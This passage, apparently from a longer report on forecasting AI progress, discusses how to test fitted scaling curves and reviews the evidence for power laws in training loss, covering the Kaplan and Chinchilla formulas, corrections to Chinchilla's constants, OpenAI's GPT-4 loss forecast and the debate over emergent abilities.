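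The formula can describe curves that simpler ones cannot. In double descent, for example, a model gets worse for a while as it grows and then improves again, but a plain power law moves in only one direction. Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four others by fitting each to results at smaller scales and predicting results at larger ones. Theirs gave the most accurate predictions on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the next best formula was most accurate on 14% and 10%.

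These results are less surprising than they may seem because the formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks, as Caballero and colleagues acknowledge, although they usually needed only a few. The results are also less useful to a forecaster than they may seem, because most of the tests used data from the region around a break, where the bend had already begun to show. To test predictions from earlier data, they trained small networks to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples, but the formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the data included runs with at least 720. When they simulated the same curve without noise, as if averaging over infinitely many runs, the fit still needed data reaching 415 examples, almost exactly the location of the break.

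"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" concludes that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the data. This is a practical form of Goodman's "grue" problem. The best protection is to know what mechanism produces the curve, because it may show where to expect a change.

### The main tests

Some tests use only existing data, and others need new data or new people. Of the tests below, the later ones are generally harder to pass by accident.

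#### Rival formulas

Researchers should fit several plausible formulas and compare them, but the comparison favors formulas with more adjustable constants. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that a loss formula with three extra constants fits the data it was fitted to better "mechanically", whether or not it is closer to the truth. One way to correct for this is the Bayesian information criterion, which Clauset and colleagues describe. It subtracts ½ ln *n* from the logarithm of the data's probability for every constant, where *n* is the number of data points.

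With 20 data points, the penalty is about 1.5 for each constant. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, one extra constant is justified only if it lowers the sum of squared errors by at least 14%. Adding one break to a power law takes three more constants, which together must lower the sum by at least 36%. This penalty guards against needless complexity within the range of the data, but it cannot show which formula will predict better outside that range.

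#### New data

An out-of-sample test compares the curve with data not used to fit it. The weakest version is leave-one-out cross-validation, in which researchers remove each point in turn, refit the curve and predict the missing point. Most of the missing points have neighbours on both sides, so this mainly tests how well the curve predicts values between known points. Forecasters need the curve to predict results at larger scales or later dates, so a better test removes the largest models or the most recent years and predicts them from the rest.

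A fitted curve is tested more severely the further it is extrapolated. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) tested a loss formula on three runs with twice the compute of the largest runs used in the fit, and the formula predicted their losses well. Compute at the frontier doubles about every five months, so this test covers only about five months of growth. Caballero and colleagues report accurate extrapolations over more than a factor of ten, and in one case over more than a factor of 100,000.

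An average error can also hide where a formula fails. *Skaling* (2026) fitted rival loss formulas to training runs that used little compute and tested them on 112 runs that used more. Its own formula had an average error of 0.6%, about a quarter that of the standard Chinchilla formula from 2022. The Chinchilla formula's error was largest, about 3.5%, on runs with close to the best ratio of data to model size, which are the runs developers care about most.

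Held-out runs no longer provide an independent test once researchers have used them to choose a formula, for example by trying ten formulas and publishing the one that best predicts those runs. Caballero and colleagues partly avoid this problem when they choose the number of breaks. They recommend setting aside the largest points within the fitting data for that choice and keeping a separate group of still larger points for the final test.

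#### Breaks

If researchers suspect that growth sped up in a particular year, they can fit one line to the whole series and then separate lines to the years before and after. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so researchers use a Chow test to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The test is valid only if they chose the year for reasons independent of the data, such as developers adopting a new training method that year.

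A researcher who searches a series for the most impressive break will usually find an apparent one, even if the series has no real break. The simulation method that Clauset and colleagues use can correct for this. The researcher generates many series with no break, searches each in the same way, and counts how often the search finds a break at least as large as the one found in the real data. The test is weak when few points follow the suspected break, as is always the case when the change is recent, so failing to find a break is then poor evidence that nothing has changed.

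#### Prediction intervals

A forecast should include a prediction interval to show how far off it is likely to be. This interval covers both the uncertainty about the trend line and the scatter of individual models around it. An interval for the growth rate leaves out the scatter, which can be large. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* uses artificial training runs to show how the prediction interval for loss widens as a forecast moves further from the data. That interval assumes that the formula and the irreducible loss are correct, so the real uncertainty is larger.

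Many published scaling curves come without an uncertainty interval. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most existing methods give only a single best estimate. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) says the same of benchmark score predictions and provides 95% intervals, which contained nearly all the observed scores. The width of these intervals came mostly from real differences between models and only slightly from uncertainty about the curve's constants, so a better estimate of the curve would not have narrowed them much.

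Intervals need testing too. An 80% interval should contain the outcome about 80% of the time, and if it does so far less often, the forecaster is overconfident. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) checked this for two neural networks that predict how a model will perform later in its training. Their 80% intervals contained 74.6% and 77.6% of the outcomes, so they were slightly too narrow.

#### Replication

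A second team can reanalyse the original data, which may expose fitting mistakes, as later refits of the loss formulas have done. It learns more by training its own models with its own code and text. If it finds the same type of curve with a different exponent, the type of curve may be a regularity, but the exponent is specific to a particular training recipe. Teams that share software and training data may also share errors, so a successful replication is stronger evidence when the teams have less in common.

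Other researchers can test a trend over calendar time by selecting models under their own rules, using different tasks and checking whether they get a similar rate. This shows whether the result depends on one group's choices, though all the groups are measuring the same period.

#### Registered forecasts

Even careful researchers already know how the past turned out when they choose a formula, a starting date and a set of models. Publishing a forecast before the outcome is known removes this advantage. To be testable, the forecast must specify which models count, how to measure them, a date and a predicted interval. Almost any result could fit a forecast that AI will "continue to improve rapidly".

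One successful prediction is weak evidence for a fitted curve, because a different formula might have predicted the same value. The evidence is much stronger when rival forecasters register different predictions, or when one method has a long record of both successes and failures. A public record also prevents people from remembering only the forecasts that came true.

### Two problems with charts of frontier models

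These tests usually assume that the data points are a fair sample and that their errors are independent. Charts of the best AI model at each date often violate both assumptions.

Many such charts include only models that set a record when they appeared, so the line can never go down. If progress stopped, the chart would have no new points, and a curve fitted to the existing ones would still rise. Luck also raises the records. If 100 equally able models took a test with some random error in its scores, the best score so far would, on average, rise from the mean to about 1.5 standard deviations above it after ten models and 2.5 after all 100. Luck on this scale could not produce years of exponential growth, but it can distort the estimated rate and hide a slowdown.

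A chart of record-setting models is suitable for showing what the best available model can do. It is less suitable for explaining progress, because it leaves out models that used similar resources and did worse. Researchers can check how much this selection matters by refitting the curve to all models above a fixed level of compute.

Successive models are also related. A new model often comes from the same company as an earlier one and shares some of its data, code and staff, and sometimes it is the same network with further training. If one model is above the trend, its successor probably will be too. By a standard approximation, 20 models give about as much information as seven independent ones if the errors of neighbouring models have a correlation of 0.5, and the margin of error should then be about 1.7 times as wide as the usual formula gives. The true correlation may be higher or lower,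 but treating it as zero makes a trend look more certain than it is.

### A test on 53 technologies

AI forecasters have only a short history to test their methods on, but other technologies have longer ones. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well past rates of improvement predict later costs. They started with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Many of the records covered only 15 or 20 years.

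They used hindcasting, which means pretending to be at a past date and forecasting years whose outcomes are already known. For each technology and each possible starting year, they calculated the average change over the previous five years and assumed that it would continue. This produced 6,391 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead. Because they forecast from every possible starting year, they could not pick only the years that worked.

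#### The random walk and its errors

Farmer and Lafond treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. If *yₜ* is the natural logarithm of cost in year *t*, then

*yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + eₜ*

where *μ* is the average yearly change, called the drift, and *eₜ* is a random shock with standard deviation *s*. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a shock has a permanent effect. An ordinary trend line makes a different assumption, which is that a bad year says nothing about the next and that costs return to the line. Forecasts that assume a random walk become less certain with time even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

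The size of the error follows from the model in a few steps. Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the past *m* yearly changes, and call this estimate *μ̂*. The forecast for *t* years ahead is the latest value plus *t·μ̂*. What actually happens is the latest value plus *t·μ* plus the shocks of the next *t* years. Subtracting the forecast from the outcome gives

*error = t(μ − μ̂) + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ)*

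An average of *m* independent changes has variance *s²/m*. The forecaster multiplies the mistake in the drift by *t*, which multiplies its variance by *t²*, so this part of the error contributes *s²t²/m*. The *t* future shocks each have variance *s²* and together contribute *s²t*. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

*variance = s²(t + t²/m)*

Future shocks cause more of the forecast error than uncertainty about the drift does, as long as the forecast covers fewer years than the data. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the drift is the larger source, and the margin of error starts to grow almost in proportion to the forecast's length.

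For example, a five-year forecast might be based on ten past yearly changes with a volatility of *s* = 0.5, which lies between the values Farmer and Lafond found for computer memory chips (0.38) and DNA sequencing (0.83). The variance is 0.25 × (5 + 2.5) = 1.875, so the standard deviation is 1.37. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, or 2.68 in natural-log units, and e^2.68 is about 15. The range therefore runs from about one-fifteenth of the forecast to about 15 times the forecast. If the quantity had been tripling every year, the central forecast would be 243-fold growth over the five years, with a range from about 17-fold to about 3,600-fold.

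Even this range is too narrow if the forecaster has to estimate *s* from the same ten changes, which is usually the case. Student's t-distribution, which has wider tails, then replaces the bell curve, and the factor of 15 becomes 22.

#### What the hindcasts showed

The errors grew with time about as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was roughly twice the predicted value. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to shocks that carry over from year to year. When they let 63% of each shock carry over, the model matched the size and distribution of the errors. In the worked example, this correction alone raises the factor of 15 to about 33.

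The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, progress tended to be somewhat slower than predicted, though the data were sparse. Forecasts improved when Farmer and Lafond used up to 16 past changes instead of five, which suggests that the rates of improvement were fairly stable. The hindcasts covered periods with several clear structural breaks, so the measured errors include the effects of those breaks. Farmer and Lafond estimated a chance of about 5% that the price of solar panels in 2030 would be at or above its 2013 level.

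This is good evidence that a trend can support a forecast without any account of its causes, contrary to Popper's stricter statements. However, Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, so a forecaster at the time would not have known which 53 to choose. The 13 they dropped include nuclear power, whose costs rose. Many of the 6,391 hindcasts also use overlapping years of the same technology, so they are not independent tests. Farmer and Lafond dealt with this by simulating data sets with the same overlaps. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) applied hindcasting to Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, and its hindcasts were dependent in the same way.

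AI capability is probably harder to forecast than the cost of a chemical. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had more volatile rates, and the length of task that AI agents can complete has grown faster than almost anything in the sample improved. Kwa and colleagues' series from 2019 to early 2025 also contains only about six yearly changes. With *m* = 6 and the same volatility of 0.5, the simple formula gives a five-year forecast a margin of error of about a factor of 19 in either direction, before allowing for shocks that carry over.

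## How well established are the power laws for training loss?

The power laws for loss are the strongest candidate for a statistical regularity in AI scaling. Several laboratories have trained large sets of models to measure them, and some have used the curves to predict the loss of much larger models and then checked the predictions. These tests support the general shape of the curve, but the constants in the formulas are less secure. They have changed when researchers trained models or counted parameters differently, and one widely used set came from fitting software that stopped too early.

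### Hestness and Kaplan

Power laws for error are older than large language models. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, mentions one that Banko and Brill found in 2001. The errors of a program that chose between easily confused words fell as a power law with the amount of text it learned from.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu looked for the same pattern in machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. They varied the size of the training set and measured error on new examples. Error followed a power law in all four fields, although no existing theory explained the exponents. According to Li and colleagues, the Baidu team also found that better network designs shifted the curve without changing its exponent.

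Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, concentrated on language and varied model size, data and compute. Some of their curves covered more than seven orders of magnitude. To predict loss from the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D* together, they used the formula

*L(N, D) = [(N₀/N)^(α/β) + D₀/D]^β*

where *N₀*, *D₀*, *α* and *β* are constants that they estimated from the data. With unlimited data, the second term disappears and loss falls as *N* to the power −*α*. With an unlimited model, the first term disappears and loss falls as *D* to the power −*β*. The formula has no irreducible loss, so it predicts a loss approaching zero when both quantities grow without limit. It can therefore be only an approximation over a limited range.

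Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. They concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers built very large models and barely increased the data. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

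### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about how to divide compute. They worked at DeepMind, where they trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the losses with a formula that researchers now usually call the Chinchilla formula, after the model they built to test their results:

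*L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β*

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *L* is the predicted loss at the end of training, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal model would have.
- *A/N^α* is the additional loss from having a limited number of parameters. *A* sets the size of this part, and the exponent *α* sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
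- *B/D^β* is the additional loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. *B* and *β* play the same roles for data as *A* and *α* do for parameters.

The loss is the sum of the three parts, so enlarging a model cannot remove the loss that comes from too little data. If *α* is 0.35, doubling the number of parameters removes about a fifth of the second part and leaves the other two unchanged.

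The formula also implies a best division of compute. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute *C* who chooses a model size *N* can afford *C*/(6*N*) tokens. Substituting this for *D* gives

*L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β*

As *N* grows, the second term falls and the third rises. Setting the derivative to zero shows that loss is lowest when *α·A/N^α* equals *β·B/D^β*. Solving for *N* gives

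*N_opt = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))*, with *G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))*

When *α* and *β* are equal, the best model size and the best amount of data both grow as the square root of compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated this growth rate in two ways that did not rely on the formula for loss. In one analysis, they trained models of each size for four lengths of time and recorded which model had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. In the other, they chose nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and used each one to train models of many sizes. At each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because smaller models had too few parameters and larger ones had seen too little text.

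These two analyses gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49 for the best model size, and the formula gave 0.46. All three are far below Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. With a thousand times the compute, an exponent of 0.73 implies training a model about 155 times larger on six times as much data, while an exponent of 0.5 implies increasing both by a factor of 32.

### A test on a large model

Hoffmann and colleagues then used their results to estimate the best model size for the amount of compute DeepMind had used to train Gopher. Their estimates ranged from 40 billion to 70 billion parameters. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about 190 times as much compute as the largest of their nine fixed budgets, so they were extrapolating a long way. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every section of the Pile, a large, varied test collection,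 and did better on most tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The result is good evidence for training smaller models on more text, but weaker evidence for the exact formula, since many other formulas would also have favoured a model much smaller than Gopher. Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different way of dividing text into tokens and a different mixture of data, so the comparison did not isolate the effects of model size and amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that Chinchilla's larger training set might have contained more of the test text. They also had only two large runs to compare and none of intermediate size. At the upper end of their data, the best model size grew more slowly than their power law implied, so the best large models might be smaller still.

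Their results became a rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects a model to be used heavily may train a smaller one on far more text, because a smaller model costs less to run. The formula still predicts such a model's loss from its size and data, so the model does not contradict it.

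### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate (the size of the training steps) had skewed Kaplan and colleagues' results. Developers usually reduce it gradually, which improves the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and measured some losses partway through it, when the learning rate was still high. A shorter schedule would have given lower losses at those points, so training on small amounts of data looked less effective than it was.

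Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested the explanation experimentally in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result on two collections of web text and traced the disagreement to three features of the procedure. Kaplan and colleagues had left the network's last layer out of their count of compute. Their warm-up, the early stage in which the learning rate rises, was too long for small models. They had also not adjusted the optimiser's settings for each model size. When Porian and colleagues corrected all three, they got excellent agreement with the Chinchilla results. The gradual reduction of the learning rate was not among the causes they identified.

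Pearce and Song, also in 2024, focused on how researchers count parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embedding parameters, the numbers that encode the vocabulary, which make up a much larger share of small models than of large ones. They account for more than a third of the 44 million parameters in the smallest model that Hoffmann and colleagues list, and about 1% of the 16 billion in the largest. The smallest model in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments had 768 parameters by their count, but it needed at least 50,257 more to encode its vocabulary.

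Leaving out embedding parameters makes small models look much smaller but hardly affects large ones. The same fall in loss then covers a wider range of sizes, so the fitted curve is flatter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, report that including embedding parameters raised Pearce and Song's estimate of *α* from 0.135 to 0.366. A smaller *α* gives a larger exponent in the formula for the best model size. If *β* is 0.366, reducing *α* from 0.366 to 0.135 raises the exponent from 0.50 to 0.73, the value Kaplan and colleagues found.

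Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov further support this explanation in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, where they reproduced the disagreement in networks with only two layers by including or excluding embedding parameters. The figure of 0.73 therefore depended on how Kaplan and colleagues trained their models and counted parameters. Kaplan's curves were smooth and fitted the data well, but the extrapolation was still biased. The bias was strongest in small models, and many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million parameters.

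### The error in the published constants

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula did not quite agree with their other two analyses. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Chinchilla Scaling*. Without the original data, they recovered 245 training runs from a chart in the Hoffmann paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its point and its loss from the point's colour. They left out five runs with unusually high losses and refitted the formula to the other 240.

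The new constants were clearly different from the original ones. The original fitting software had averaged the errors over all the runs when it should have added them. This made the result so small that the software stopped before finding the best fit, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The same fault had produced a confidence interval of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

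The original paper also rounded *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28 in its main text. The formula raises the number of training tokens, which is in the billions or trillions, to that power, so even a small change in *β* matters. At 100 billion tokens, the rounding makes the data part of the loss about 13% too large.

The table compares the constants and applies each set to Chinchilla, with its 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

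| | Original, rounded | Original, unrounded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| *α* | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| *β* | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The predicted losses differ by less than 3%, but the part due to limited data is almost twice as large under the unrounded original constants as under the corrected ones. The optimal model under the original constants is therefore smaller and trained on more data. With Chinchilla's compute, the optimum is about 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens under the original constants, and about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens under the corrected ones. The corrected optimum is close to the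 model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

The recommendations diverge further at larger scales. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For that much compute, the original constants give about 0.9 trillion parameters and 94 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.77. The corrected constants give 2.3 trillion parameters and 36 trillion tokens, with a predicted loss of 1.86. Both forecasts extrapolate far beyond the data, so the corrected one could still be wrong.

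Some of the corrected constants are still very uncertain. The standard error of *B* is 1,293, more than half the estimate, because raising *B* and *β* together gives nearly the same losses within the range of the data. The exponent for the best model size is much more certain, at 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, and it agrees with the two analyses that did not use the formula.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the parameter counts reported in the original paper differ by up to 15.2% from those a standard calculation gives. When they refitted the formula using three versions of the counts, the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter each time. But when they shifted every model's count up or down by a constant, *α* ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Such an error resembles leaving out embedding parameters, because it changes the counts of small models proportionally more than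 those of large ones. Schaeffer and colleagues used the data and software of Besiroglu and colleagues, so neither reanalysis shows whether other laboratories would get the same constants from new training runs.

### Irreducible loss and the choice of formula

Barkeshli and colleagues argue that fits without an irreducible loss can understate exponents more than twofold. The Chinchilla formula shows how. On logarithmic axes, with unlimited data, the slope of total loss against model size is

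*slope = −α · (L − E)/L*

The slope therefore depends on the share of the loss that scale can still remove. With the corrected constants and unlimited data, loss falls from 2.61 at 100 million parameters to 1.98 at 10 billion. A power law through these two points has an exponent of 0.06. Subtracting the irreducible loss of 1.82 first raises the exponent to 0.35.

The exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues reported for compute therefore can't be compared directly with the exponents in the Chinchilla formula. The Chinchilla exponents are larger, but near Chinchilla's scale they imply slower progress in total loss. Under the Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute, divided optimally between parameters and data, removes about a third of the loss above *E* but reduces the total by less than 3%. Kaplan and colleagues' curve gives a reduction of 11%.

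Estimates of how much further the loss can fall also depend on the estimate of *E*, the irreducible loss. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of *E* has a standard error of 0.03, and Chinchilla's predicted loss is only 0.16 above that estimate. An error of 0.03 in *E* would therefore change the estimated reducible loss by about a fifth.

Barkeshli and colleagues also criticise the Chinchilla formula, which assumes that one value of *α* applies to every amount of data and one value of *β* to every model size. They prefer to fit a separate power law, with its own irreducible loss, for each fixed amount of data or fixed model size. To find the best division of compute, they use a small neural network to estimate losses between the measured points. The network predicted loss more accurately than the formula, even for runs it was not trained on. They see little theoretical basis for the formula,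 though they grant it is easy to interpret and useful for finding the best division of compute.

This is a good argument for using more flexible methods within the range of the data. It is less persuasive for forecasts of much larger runs, because there is little reason to expect a flexible network to follow the right curve beyond its training examples. Barkeshli and colleagues' results also support the power-law shape when one variable is held fixed. In all but one of their cases, the power law had a mean squared error 5 to 100 times smaller than that of an exponential curve approaching a floor. An exponential is fairly easy to beat because it flattens much faster than a power law, so a slowly bending curve would be a harder test.

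Poor reporting makes many other fits hard to judge. Of the 51 papers in Li and colleagues' survey, 45 fitted a quantified scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 provided their analysis code. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or compute, one of the choices behind the difference between Kaplan's results and Chinchilla's. Most papers that stated the number of data points used fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how far researchers can safely extrapolate.

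### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI described a much longer extrapolation in its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023. Its researchers fitted a power law with an irreducible loss to the losses of smaller models, which were trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, they used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

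They also accurately predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from part of HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Predicting a coding score is harder in principle than predicting loss, because the forecaster must also know how success on a task depends on scale.

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss is some of the best evidence that the curve can hold far beyond the data it was fitted to, because OpenAI made the forecast before the outcome was known. But outsiders cannot check it fully, since the report did not disclose GPT-4's size, its training compute or the details of its data. OpenAI also chose what to publish, and a company has less reason to publicise a forecast that failed. The success shows that a laboratory with control over its own training recipe can predict the loss of a much larger run, but it does not give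 other laboratories constants they can use.

### Where the laws apply

A loss curve describes models trained with the same recipe and data source and tuned to the same standard. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by a practitioner, argues that the clear laws cover only how loss on text from one fixed source depends on the number of parameters and the amount of training data from that source. People also use "scaling" to mean improving data quality, letting a model reason for longer or training it further by rewarding good answers. These changes may help, but the curves above do not predict their effects.

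Loss depends partly on the text used to measure it, because some text is inherently more predictable. As the essay points out, a good model may have a lower loss on a difficult mathematics textbook than on a rambling personal blog. The textbook follows conventions, while the blogger may change the subject or mention an unknown friend. A developer could therefore report a lower loss by switching to more predictable text, without having a better model. Comparisons between laboratories can mislead in the same way unless both measure loss on the same text and allow for differences in how they divide it into tokens.

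Tuning matters because the curve is meant to show the lowest loss that each combination of model size and data can reach. Researchers approximate this by trying several learning rates and other settings, but they can run fewer trials with large models. A choice that works at small scale may also fail at large scale. For example, the essay says that simple optimisers cannot keep reducing loss as models grow, and it attributes smooth scaling partly to years of work removing such bottlenecks.

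Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also does not describe a model that sees the same text many times, because they trained each model on less than one pass through their data. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, report from earlier work that repeating text remains effective for up to about four passes and brings no further benefit after about 16. They also cite departures from the usual curves in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and in models that look up information in a separate database.

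Within these limits, researchers at Baidu, OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and universities have found the same shape of curve. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, call the existence of scaling laws a "remarkably consistent empirical finding", though they add that limits on data, model size or compute break the assumptions behind the laws. The laboratories share some methods and types of network, so their results are not fully independent. But they used different text, software and ranges of scale, so a shared error is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

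The advice to increase model size and data at similar rates has also held up fairly well. Hoffmann and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their fixed-budget experiment on another collection of web text and on computer code. Later work by Anil and colleagues at Google and by Bi and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek broadly agrees, according to Besiroglu and colleagues. But the DeepSeek team found that the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on the quality of the data. Barkeshli and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the best ratio would change with scale under a different way of setting initial parameters and learning rates.

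The exponents, the irreducible loss and the best ratio therefore depend on the training recipe. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* used results from 485 published models to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws and develop advice for fitting them to new families of models. A developer with a new recipe has to train a series of smaller models and re-estimate the constants before using the curve to plan a large run.

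## Do the laws for loss predict what models can do?

A developer who correctly predicts a model's loss still does not know what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a large sample of text, while success on a task may depend on very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model gives the right answers rises from 0.1 to 1. Its loss on those tokens falls from 2.3 to zero, but its average loss falls by only 0.00023, too little to notice on a loss curve.

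A forecast of ability from compute therefore also needs evidence about how performance on the task depends on loss.

### The weak and strong scaling hypotheses

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish between weak and strong scaling hypotheses. The weak hypothesis is that loss on held-out data falls as a power law of training compute. The strong hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as loss falls.

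Researchers often argue from the weak hypothesis to the strong one using what Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the compression hypothesis. A model cannot have memorised text it has never seen, so it must learn compact patterns to predict such text well, and the best patterns may describe the world that produced the text. Some experiments support this idea. For example, a language model trained on the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board that influenced its choice of moves. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that researchers have done little to measure how the complexity of what a model has learned changes during training.

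Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that only the weak hypothesis is falsifiable as stated. It would be false if loss stopped falling as compute grew. The strong hypothesis does not specify which abilities will appear or at what scale, so if a larger model gains no new ability, a supporter can answer that the next one will. They also consider the weak hypothesis uninteresting by itself, because people care about loss mainly for what it implies about ability.

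The weak hypothesis is harder to refute than they suggest. A power law with an irreducible loss also flattens, so a supporter could respond to a flattening curve by raising the estimate of the irreducible loss. A training run seriously tests the hypothesis only if someone fixes the constants beforehand, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

### Naming the ability in advance

Supporters of scaling who say that the next model will succeed are sometimes right. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes one such case, involving Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times the compute and no major change of design. But nobody had predicted that this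 much compute would be enough, so PaLM's success did not test a hypothesis.

A version of the strong hypothesis that specifies the ability and the scale in advance avoids the objection, because it can turn out to be false. For example, someone might predict that models built with a given recipe will solve fewer than 5% of three-digit additions at 10²² FLOP and more than 50% at 10²³. The prediction must include the recipe because, as Wei and colleagues note, better training data may allow an ability to appear at a smaller scale. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers make exact predictions of this kind and register them before training.

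However, the exact version leaves out part of the original claim. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use "emergent" for abilities that appear both sharply and unpredictably, so a correctly predicted ability does not qualify. A failed prediction about addition would also refute only the claim about addition, so a supporter could still expect other abilities to emerge.

A forecaster who can't predict which abilities will appear could still predict how many. Wei and colleagues mention dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. A forecaster could have predicted that a model with ten times PaLM's compute would beat chance on at least a third of them. This prediction would also have been testable, but the forecaster would have needed a reason to choose a third, and past gains on other tasks would have been weak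 evidence for that number.

An exact prediction about an ability also needs a test that measures that ability. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin discuss reports that GPT-4 had an IQ of 150 and Claude 3 an IQ of 100. They regard these numbers as meaningless, because the models' results lack the correlations that justify treating human scores as a measure of general intelligence. A prediction about a model's IQ score would be falsifiable, but we would learn little about the model's intelligence if it came true.

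### The debate over emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In one of their examples, GPT-3 models' scores on arithmetic problems stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump at about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while some with 3 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did far better. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted these gains.

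Wei and colleagues recognised that scoring methods might explain some of the jumps. A test that requires an exact match gives no credit for an answer that is almost right. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were near chance. They considered this explanation incomplete, partly because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where answers aren't long enough to be partly right.

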